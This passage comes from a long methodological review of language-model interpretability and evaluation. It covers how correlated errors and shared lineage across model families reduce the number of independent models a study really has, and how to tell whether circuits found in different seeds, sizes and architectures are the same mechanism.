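The ratio equals 17 if all the components have the same variance and 1 if a single component has all of it. On VQAv2, the largest component accounted for 58% of the variance and the ratio was 2.86. The ratio was 3.59 on TextVQA and 2.49 on GQA. Bugaud concludes that the 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than about three independent voters.

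The participation ratio overstates how many independent models a set is worth for estimating an average. The participation ratio of a correlation matrix equals N / [1 + (N − 1)q], where q is the average of the squared correlations. The formula for the effective number is the same but uses the correlations without squaring them. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the participation ratio comes out larger. With the unsquared correlations, the 17 models are worth about 1.7. The participation ratio counts the different ways in which the models' scores vary, while the effective number measures how precisely we know their average. A paper that reports an "effective number of models" should make clear which measure it uses.

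Bugaud also checked how much the extra siblings contributed to a vote in which more accurate models had more weight. Together, the best models from each of the eight families scored 86.63% on VQAv2, compared with 86.70% for all 17 models, and both groups scored 64.02% on GQA. On TextVQA, adding the other nine models raised the score from 85.13% to 85.87%, probably because several Qwen2.5-VL models were among the best at reading text.

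### Shared errors on multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues used only text and far more models. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models wouldn't count as similar just because both were often right.

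On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13%. On HELM, with four options, the average was 60%, and random guessing would give 33%. If we rescale both so that guessing is 0 and complete agreement is 1, the averages are 0.34 and 0.40, so the two leaderboards differ less than the raw figures do.

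Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which characteristics go with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 0.066 to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 0.076. Together they would raise the predicted rate for two models of average accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.54. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, coming from the same company added only 0.022.

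Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that their agreement is 0.135 higher, about six times the effect of sharing a company. On the Hugging Face data, the increase is 0.05. So choosing the best model from each of several companies may give a less independent set than choosing weaker ones. But strong models may instead agree more because the questions they still get wrong have a single tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

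In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues took the difference between each model's rating and a human rating as the model's error, and correlated these errors between models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted correlation was 0.65. By the formula above, 20 such models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. This is probably too low, because the same human rating was subtracted from both models' ratings, so any oddity in the human's judgement looks like an error that the two models share.

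Kim and colleagues also used these ratings to simulate hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, the share expected from five or six firms choosing independently at random. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly. Still, the same 20 models can be worth 1.5 independent models for one purpose and five or six for another.

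### Diversity when no answer is correct

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a task with no right answers, so they could not measure correlated errors. They asked 16 models from ten families to interpret each of 15 invented psychotherapy cases 30 times, and analysed 7,082 of the responses. The cases were short descriptions in Spanish without a diagnosis, and the models could choose among ten therapeutic approaches.

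They measured diversity with the Vendi score. Another model first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The researcher then makes a table of the similarities between all the texts, finds its eigenvalues and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Sixteen identical texts would score 1, and sixteen texts with nothing in common would score 16. The average for the 16 models was 1.69, and no run scored above 1.91.

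The texts were bound to be similar because they were all about the same patient, in the same language and with the same prescribed sections. A better comparison is with sixteen texts that a single model wrote about one case, which scored 1.43 on average. Using sixteen models instead of one therefore added about 0.26. Vega-Barbas and colleagues, who added this comparison after seeing the main results, regard 0.26 as a minimum because the single-model texts came from prompts that listed the therapeutic approaches in different orders, which made the texts somewhat more varied.

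The study also included four pairs of models, each with two sizes from one family. Vega-Barbas and colleagues calculated each model's dissent, which is the average distance between its text and the other models' texts. The smaller model had higher dissent in the Claude and Mistral pairs, by 0.007 and 0.012, while the larger model had higher dissent in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs, by 0.002 and 0.006. All four differences were larger than chance variation between runs would explain, so one pair could not have represented the others.

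Siblings were still more alike than unrelated models. Across five pairs of related models (these four pairs plus two generations of Gemini), the spread in dissent within pairs was about half the spread between model lines. This fits Bugaud's finding that ρw is higher than ρb but well below 1, though the spread in dissent measures something different, because two models can dissent equally while disagreeing with the rest in opposite ways.

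### What tests of lineage can detect

Developers don't always disclose how their models are related. In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. Several groups have developed tests that could reveal such connections.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests whether two models were trained independently by comparing their weights. Each layer of a transformer has thousands of hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely. So if two models started from separate random weights, unit 5 in one should be no more similar to unit 5 in the other than to unit 900.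 If one model descends from the other, the units should still line up. The test matches the most similar units in the two models, checks whether the matching preserves their order, and combines the results across layers into a p-value.

They tried this test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens after it was derived from Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Someone who tested both models might think they had covered two families. A second version of the test works on models with different architectures.

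Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. To check for false alarms, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same corpus with the same method, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, as they should for independent models. The different sizes of Pythia should also test as independent for the same reason, and so should a small model that its developer trained from random weights by distillation. A low p-value shows that two models share a lineage, but the test can't establish that their results are independent evidence.

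However, separately trained siblings do resemble each other in how the overall size of their weights changes with depth. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that an existing test, which matches weight matrices, gave different sizes of one series scores about as low as those of unrelated models. They then tried a simpler measure, taking the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer and comparing how it changed with depth in the two models. On this measure, models from one series were noticeably more alike than unrelated models, though less alike than models with a common pretrained ancestor. The shared training recipe is a plausible reason. The siblings' circuits need not be equally similar, since very different circuits could have weights of the same overall size.

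Weights are not available for closed models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, therefore infer relatedness from outputs, using a method from genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants, or alleles. If P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) are the probabilities that two models continue prompt g with token a, the similarity of the models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²],

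where each sum runs over all prompts and tokens, and the distance between them is −log S. When the tokenizers differ, Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters of each continuation. They found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each gave a good balance of cost and precision. An algorithm then builds a family tree from the distances.

The trees for 111 open and 45 closed models largely matched what was known about their families. Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict benchmark scores. They tested these predictions by holding out a whole family at a time, because scores can be highly correlated within a family. If they had held out single models, they could have predicted a model's score from others in its family.

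Similar outputs can come from shared weights, shared data or similar fine-tuning, and the outputs alone don't show which. Comparing outputs can also mislead about descent. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than the original Llama did, although the original Llama started from separate weights. When counting evidence, it is useful both to test weights, which can rule out hidden descent, and to compare outputs, which can reveal that models with separate origins still behave alike.

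### Two sizes with a shared ancestor

Lineage can change how we interpret a comparison of sizes. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, examined how 12 small models represent 21 emotions, such as "hostile" and "grateful". Jeong gave each model short passages describing people with each emotion, recorded the model's internal activations at the last token, and averaged them to get one vector per emotion. Jeong then calculated how similar every pair of emotions was within each model, and compared these similarities between models using a rank correlation, ρ. ρ is high when emotions that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, for example if both models place "nervous" near "anxious" and far from "blissful".

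Five of the six families gave very similar tables. The ten possible pairs of their instruction-tuned models had an average ρ of 0.834. The highest value, 0.919, was for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong treats this pair as two sizes of one family, and concludes that family identity is visible in how models represent emotions.

A more specific explanation is that Llama 3.2 3B is one of the small models Meta made from Llama 3.1 8B by pruning and distillation. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the pruning from the weights and identified which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from.

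Jeong's other figures fit this explanation. Across the five families, ρ between the base model and its instruction-tuned version ranged from 0.918 to 0.985. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas were about as similar to each other as Llama 3.2 3B was to its own base model. The emotions were also most distinct at nearly the same relative depth in the two sizes, 39% and 38% of the way through, as one might expect if one model has the other's layers.

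This doesn't prove that pruning and distillation caused the high correlation. The other nine pairs averaged 0.825, so this pair couldn't have been much higher, and the two Llamas probably also share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Separating these causes would require a 3-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on Llama's data. Until then, it seems best to leave this pair out when asking whether separately trained sizes represent emotions alike. The other pairs still support Jeong's main finding that different families represent emotions in similar ways.

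### What correlated answers leave out

There are two reasons not to put Bugaud's correlations into the formula and conclude that six models in an interpretability paper are worth 1.5 independent ones.

Some questions are harder than others, and if every model gets the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, their scores will be highly correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their measure. Looking only at shared errors removes the effect of questions that every model gets right, but some wrong answers are still more plausible than others.

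At the opposite extreme, suppose the whole between-family correlation of 0.53 comes from the questions and not from the models. Removing it leaves a correlation within families of (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.3. Six models from one family would then be worth 2.4 independent models, three from each of two families would be worth 3.8, and one from each of six families would be worth 6. The truth is probably between these figures and the much lower ones in the table, since models from different families share training data as well as questions.

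The other reason is that the formula treats everything the models share as error. Jeong found that five families represent emotions in nearly the same way, and that agreement is the evidence for a general claim about language models. If we used the average ρ of 0.834 as the correlation in the formula, the five models would be worth 1.15, and closer agreement would lower that number further. We need the correlations between errors, meaning the ways results from individual models would mislead us about transformers in general. This is the same condition that made independence relevant to confirmation.

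None of these studies estimates how strongly interpretability findings are correlated within or between families. Kim and colleagues, Bugaud, and Vega-Barbas and colleagues all compared what models answered or wrote. Jeong examined the models' internals, but only one kind of representation. To estimate ρw and ρb for circuits, researchers could look for a few dozen different circuits in the same twenty or so models and record how well each circuit accounts for each model's behaviour. They would then have to separate circuits that are common across all families from those that tend to recur only within one. Correlated wrong answers are a reason to suspect correlated circuits, but two models can reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

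### Why a few families give unreliable standard errors

Even if researchers correctly treat families as the units, they usually have very few of them. A standard error is an estimate of how far an average might be from the true value, based on the variation between units. With many units, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average. With few, we can't estimate the variation well, so the interval has to be wider. It extends 2.6 standard errors with six independent families, 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. If there is no real effect, someone who uses the ordinary cut-off of 1.96 will still find one about 11% of the time with six families, 19% with three and 30% with two, instead of the intended 5%.

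Regression makes the problem worse. Cluster-robust standard errors, the usual way to allow for clusters such as families, are calculated from how far the data lie from the fitted line. But the line was fitted to those same few clusters, so the distances are too small, and so are the standard errors. Didenko and colleagues, citing the economists Cameron and Miller, give about 50 clusters as a common minimum, and hardly any interpretability paper could include 50 families. Even if each model counts as its own cluster, they estimate that a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 models has a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12%.

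Running each model more often doesn't solve this, as two results from Vega-Barbas and colleagues show. They expected more diversity on cases written to allow several interpretations, but found slightly less, by 0.02 on the Vendi score. The 95% interval for that difference excluded zero (0.006 to 0.033) when they treated all 30 runs of each case as independent, but included zero when they treated each case as a single observation. They also estimated that related models differ about half as much as unrelated ones, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.50. They point out that this interval is narrow because they resampled runs, although the comparison depends on only five pairs of models.

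Pairs of models can create the same false impression of precision. Kim and colleagues' 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them. If the regression treated the pairs as independent, its standard errors (0.003 or less for the coefficients above from the Hugging Face data) are too small.

Whether families are the right units depends on the claim. Didenko and colleagues cite Abadie and colleagues, who show that whether an analysis needs to allow for clusters depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned treatments, not only on whether members of a cluster are correlated. A researcher making a claim about transformers in general has in effect sampled families and then taken several sizes from each.

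Venkatesh's comparison of attention types has the most severe form of this problem because it includes only one family for each type. Calculating a standard error for the effect of attention type requires knowing how much two families with the same type differ, and the study has no such pair. Testing more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 would not help. Adding a second family for each type would make it possible to calculate a standard error, but the 95% interval would still extend 4.3 standard errors on each side.

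## Finding the same mechanism in other seeds and sizes

Before using another model as evidence for or against a claim, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same result. This is easy for benchmark answers, which can be compared directly, but harder for mechanisms, because no two trained networks match part for part, even if they differ only in seed.

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four attention heads each. These heads track the adjectives attached to each noun, and the researcher reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same head numbers in another model. If someone retrained Pythia-14M with a new seed, head 3 might track the adjectives instead.

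Layer numbers are meaningful because each layer works on the output of the one before, but they are ambiguous when models differ in depth. Layer 4 is two thirds of the way through Pythia-14M but only a sixth of the way through Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers.

### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since no two brains match cell for cell. They compare cells by gene expression, by wiring or by when they fire. Trott proposes five similar "axes of correspondence" for circuits in language models.

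| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they | Example claim about heads that do X |
|---|---|---|
| functional | do the same job | Every model tested has heads that do X. |
| developmental | form at a similar point in training | Heads that do X form after about 2 billion tokens. |
| positional | lie at a similar depth, absolute or relative | Heads that do X lie halfway through the network. |
| relational | connect to other components in a similar way | Heads that do X lie in the layer just after heads that do Y. |
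| configurational | have a similar geometry in their weights or activations | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight-space. |

Each point in weight-space is one possible setting of a network's weights. Trott doesn't claim that the list is complete or that the axes matter equally.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the mechanism that meets most of these criteria. It lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. Suppose a text mentions "Kofi Annan" and later repeats "Kofi". If each name is one token, the circuit works as follows.

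1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies some information across. The model's representation of "Annan" now includes the fact that "Kofi" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Kofi", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token that followed "Kofi" earlier on, and finds "Annan".
3. The induction head copies "Annan" forward, which makes it a more probable next token.

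The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) uses "induction head" for both the pair of heads and the second head alone, so two studies that count induction heads may be counting different things.

Olsson and colleagues linked these heads to in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning as the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. The more a model benefits from earlier text, the further this number falls below zero. Researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads cause this drop in loss.

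Trott notes that heads with this function appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. They also match on the relational axis, but only by definition, because an induction head needs a previous-token head to work with. The developmental match depends partly on the training recipe, since induction heads form later when the training texts are longer, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The Pythia models all trained on sequences of the same length, which could explain their similar timing.

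Models can also share a function but rely on it to different degrees. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models predicted artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest got much worse but still beat chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

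When Trott wrote, he knew of no work on induction heads along the configurational axis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) has since made such a match look unlikely, at least in its simplest form. It compares nine seeds of Pythia-70M, in which each token's internal representation is a list of 512 numbers. A feature is a direction in these activations that stands for some property of the text. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features in one seed had a close counterpart in another, but the two seeds used different coordinates. The paper measures the distance between the rotation that best lines up one seed's activations with another's and the rotation that changes nothing. This distance would be zero if the seeds had the same coordinates, and about √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. It averaged 31.99 over 56 comparisons.

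This result is about activations in general, not particular heads. Still, a head's weights operate on those coordinates, so weights that do the same job in two seeds will probably look unrelated unless someone first rotates one model's coordinates to match the other's. Comparing attention scores, as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does, avoids this problem because the scores relate tokens to tokens and don't depend on a model's internal coordinates.

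### Trott's experiment on previous-token heads

Trott used attention scores to test the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He deliberately chose a very simple mechanism and a narrow set of models because, if generalisation is possible at all, it should be possible there.

He examined nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, which makes 36 models. He tested each at 16 checkpoints, 12 of them from the first 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The test sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

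R_h = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ A_h(i, i − 1),

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j, and the sum runs from i = 2 to n. A head that always looks at the previous token and nowhere else scores 1. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

At every size, the highest score began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

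These correlations are impressive, but they are weaker evidence that the curves match than they seem. Most of the checkpoints come before the rise, and Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000. Two curves that stay low over the same early checkpoints and then climb will correlate strongly even if one climbs more steeply or somewhat sooner.

The heads' position in the network was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Relative depth matched only loosely across sizes, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

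In larger models, attention to the previous token started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. All three trends were statistically significant, and with nine seeds per size they are unlikely to come from a few unusual runs. However, they are based on four sizes of one family, in which depth, width, learning rate and the number of heads change along with parameter count. Pythia-14M has 24 heads, while Pythia-410M has 384. Trott took the highest score in each model, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the typical head is no different. That could explain some of the trend, particularly in the peak.

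Trott also found that the trajectories of two different-sized models were more similar when both models were larger. He suggests this may fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger models trained on more data become more alike. Much of the effect may come from Pythia-14M, whose seeds formed a tight cluster well apart from the other sizes.

Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the experiment doesn't test the functional axis. It doesn't show whether the models use the information these heads pick up.

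### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did test function in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used one run of each Pythia size and looked for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit had to keep at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when they corrupted the rest of the model.

Tigges and colleagues studied indirect object identification in the most detail. In this task, the correct continuation of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 does this, and Tigges and colleagues found a similar algorithm in Pythia-160M. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and S-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end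 of the sentence, while copy suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

To test whether other models use the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced that step. These ratios were generally above 50% in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. They left out Pythia-70M because it never learned the task.

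The algorithm also stayed the same when the heads implementing it changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. A claim about that head would therefore have failed to replicate even in the same network a little later in training.

The algorithm differed between some sizes. Duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words, appeared in the larger models' circuits but not in Pythia-160M's. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The scores measure how much the steps found in Pythia-160M matter in the other models, so a model with a score just above 50% could also rely heavily on steps that Pythia-160M lacks.

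The timing was also similar across sizes. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training in all the models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn tasks in order of how often the training text requires them, and every Pythia model was trained on the same text. They acknowledge that they can't tell from one family whether their results hold outside Pythia.

### The same behaviour from different layers

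Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They took 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how closely the two uses of a word were related, and measured how far apart a model's representations of the word were in each pair. Distances in Pythia-14M explained 15% of the variation in the human ratings, and those in Pythia-410M explained 52%.

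In the standard run of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated". Ablating them hurt performance more than ablating two other heads in the same layer.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the measurements of performance and attention, but not the ablations, on nine more seeds. Performance jumped at similar checkpoints in every seed, and attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the others.

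### Is the same function enough?

The mechanism's timing therefore replicated in nine seeds, but its layer did not. A claim that the mechanism "replicated in nine seeds" can be checked only if it specifies which property is meant.

Trott considers function the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same mechanism, and probably the only axis they must share, since evolution too has produced different structures that do the same job. He therefore largely accepts the objection that heads doing the same job in two models are the same mechanism, regardless of when or where they formed. But he argues that the other axes still add information. It is useful to know that two circuits with the same function form at different times, especially if something else about the models explains the difference. The case that two circuits are one mechanism is also stronger if they match in development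 as well as function.

The objection seems right for the claim that models of a certain kind have some mechanism for X. But it doesn't help a researcher trying to find the mechanism in a new model, who needs to know roughly where to look and which other heads the mechanism should connect to.

Whether two models match in function also depends on how hard the test is, so function is less clear-cut than the objection assumes. On the original sentences, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M both had heads that attended to the disambiguating word. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of", like an ordinary previous-token head. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither head did this for the verb in sentences where a verb settled the meaning. Several heads in Pythia-410M still attended to the disambiguating word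 after both changes. So the two models match only if the function is described narrowly.

Ablation can miss what a head does, because some transformers have backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Ablating the chosen heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. Rivière and Trott think several heads in the larger model may have overlapping functions.

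### Seeds as the baseline for comparing sizes

Size might explain that thirtyfold difference, but Rivière and Trott ablated heads in only one run of each size. To attribute a difference to size, we need to know how much two runs of the same size differ.

Suppose a measurement is normally distributed across seeds with standard deviation s, and model size has no effect on it. One run of a small model and one run of a large model will still differ by more than s about 48% of the time. With nine runs of each, the averages will differ by that much only about 3% of the time. In Pythia-14M, two runs have their key heads in different layers about half the time. A researcher with one run per size could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of scale.

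Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 additional runs, which provide this baseline for Pythia up to 410 million parameters. Seeds of one size usually reached similar accuracy, but they agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. κ was about 0.7 near step 1,000 and about 0.5 by the end of training. The researchers think it was higher early on because the models all began with the same wrong default answers.

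Seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If the developers had trained only one run of that size, they would have had a one in five chance of getting a run like these, and someone comparing sizes might then have concluded that performance gets worse above 160 million parameters.

The two outliers are only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, even though none of the 40 smaller runs had the same trouble. If two of the 50 runs had failed at random, there would have been about a 4% chance that both were in the largest size, and about an 18% chance that both were in the same size, whichever it was. Ten seeds per size are enough to compare averages but not to learn much about rare failures.

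Many reported differences between sizes have no such baseline. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B and 12B learned indirect object identification more slowly than the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at about the pace of Pythia-160M. They had one run of each model, so the slower learning could come from size or from those particular runs. The same goes for the 3-billion-parameter model that stayed above chance without its induction heads, unless the researchers had other runs to compare it with.

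Trott concedes that the shortage of released seeds and checkpoints makes such comparisons hard, but points out that studying position or connections between heads doesn't require checkpoints. If a family has extra seeds only at its small sizes, researchers can use the spread among those seeds as a rough estimate of the spread at larger sizes. This assumes the spread stays about the same as models grow, and the two failed runs of Pythia-410M are a reason for caution.

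## Testing a claim across families and architectures

Testing a claim on a second model family checks many rival explanations at once, because the training text, tokenizer, training recipe and often the architecture all change. If the test uses the released assistants, post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, changes too. But if the families give different results, any of these changes could be the cause.

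Venkatesh bases a claim about architecture on such a difference, and the study reports enough detail to check how well the numbers support it.

### Two kinds of attention

In multi-head attention, head i computes

softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ,

where Qᵢ, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the head's queries, keys and values for the tokens in the text, and d is the length of each query and key. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into shares of attention that add up to 1. While it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory.

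Grouped-query attention saves memory because query heads that share a key-value head need only one stored copy of its keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only 2 key-value heads, so it stores a sixth as much as it would with one key-value head per query head. Ablating one key-value head in this model disables six query heads, while ablating a head in Pythia disables only that head. Venkatesh expects the sharing to create a bottleneck that multi-head attention lacks.

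### What Venkatesh found

Venkatesh ranked each model's heads by their importance to a task, then switched them off in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. Performance on indirect object identification was the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Performance on induction was prediction error on repeated sequences of random tokens, and performance on factual recall was accuracy on single-token facts, such as the capital of France. The "shared" facts are those all three models in a family knew, and the "own" facts are those the particular model knew.

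| Model | Query heads in total | Query heads per key-value head | Indirect object | Induction | Facts, shared | Facts, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

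The last four columns give the number of ablations. Qwen2.5 needed fewer than Pythia in every comparison, but only two Pythia models count in the induction column, because Pythia-160M predicted the repeated tokens worse than chance and had no working circuit to damage.

The key heads in Qwen2.5 also changed location with size. For indirect object identification, the most important head was in the last layer (layer 23) of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but in the first layer (layer 0) of both larger models. For factual recall, it moved from layer 4 to layer 0. Switching off attention in layer 0 cut factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

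Venkatesh calls this a phase transition above a critical scale. However, only one model is below the supposed threshold. It is a single training run and has 24 layers, while the other two models have 28. Without other seeds of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, we can't tell whether its key heads are elsewhere because of its size or because of that particular run.

### Counting the same thing in both families

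The ablation counts are not directly comparable, because each ablation disables six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. On indirect object identification, Pythia-1.4B loses 80% of its performance when two query heads are disabled, while Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 80% when six are disabled. Pythia's circuit is therefore more concentrated when measured in query heads.

The induction results may reverse too. The six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B, if each removed a different key-value head, and fewer than 36 if any targeted the same one.

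The key-value head is arguably the natural unit in Qwen2.5, since the query heads can't be separated from the values they share, and using it is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many parts to monitor. But then part of the result follows from the definition of grouped-query attention, and we don't need an experiment to know that removing a key-value head affects every query head that shares it.

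Factual recall still shows a large difference on shared facts, with 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B against six in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But this is also the task on which Venkatesh treated the families differently. The Pythia models completed sentences and had 84 shared facts, while the Qwen2.5 models answered questions and had 230. On the facts that Pythia-6.9B itself could recall, it needed only four ablations, fewer than the seven query heads that one ablation disables in Qwen2.5-7B.

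The text and tables are also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table and one sentence of the text give one ablation for factual recall, but another sentence gives eight. If the correct number is eight, the circuit became more concentrated between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but if it is one, the circuit only moved.

### Damage to a circuit or to the whole model

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for indirect object identification and factual recall belong to the same key-value head in layer 0. The tasks have little in common, so it would be surprising if one component contained the specific mechanism for both. A simpler explanation is that every later layer depends on the output of layer 0, and a model that loses much of this output does badly at almost everything.

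Venkatesh's main control switched off a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the model can still do the tasks after some ablations, but not that the damage from the layer 0 ablation is specific to those tasks. Two better controls would be to switch off the other key-value heads in layer 0 and to measure how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text.

General damage could also explain a finding that Venkatesh considers promising for safety monitoring. In Qwen2.5, the same heads mattered most for easy and hard facts, whereas in Pythia the most important heads differed between the two. A component that the whole model needs would rank highest for both kinds of fact.

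### The experiment that would settle it

Venkatesh concedes that the study can't fully separate architecture from training, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. The objections above make that preference hard to justify, though they don't show that the explanation is wrong.

A direct test would be to train the same network with multi-head and with grouped-query attention, on the same text in the same order, with one tokenizer and one recipe. Each type would need several seeds, because with three runs per type, even a perfect separation in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in 20. With five, it would occur one time in 252. The researcher could then run Venkatesh's tasks with identical prompts for every model and report damage per query head as well as per ablation.

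Varying the number of key-value heads would be even more informative, for example using 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in a network with 16 query heads. If sharing key-value heads concentrates circuits, concentration should rise steadily as their number falls. Grouped-query attention uses fewer parameters, so the researcher would also have to decide whether to hold the network's width or its parameter count constant. Many laboratories could afford these experiments at Pythia-160M's size, but the experiments would miss any effect that only appears above a billion parameters.

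### More families with the same attention

Without matched training, an easier way to improve the test is to include several families that share an attention type. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used CircuitKIT, the software library they present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, to find circuits in one model from each of six families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2. One of their tasks was again indirect object identification.

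They scored each circuit by

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt),

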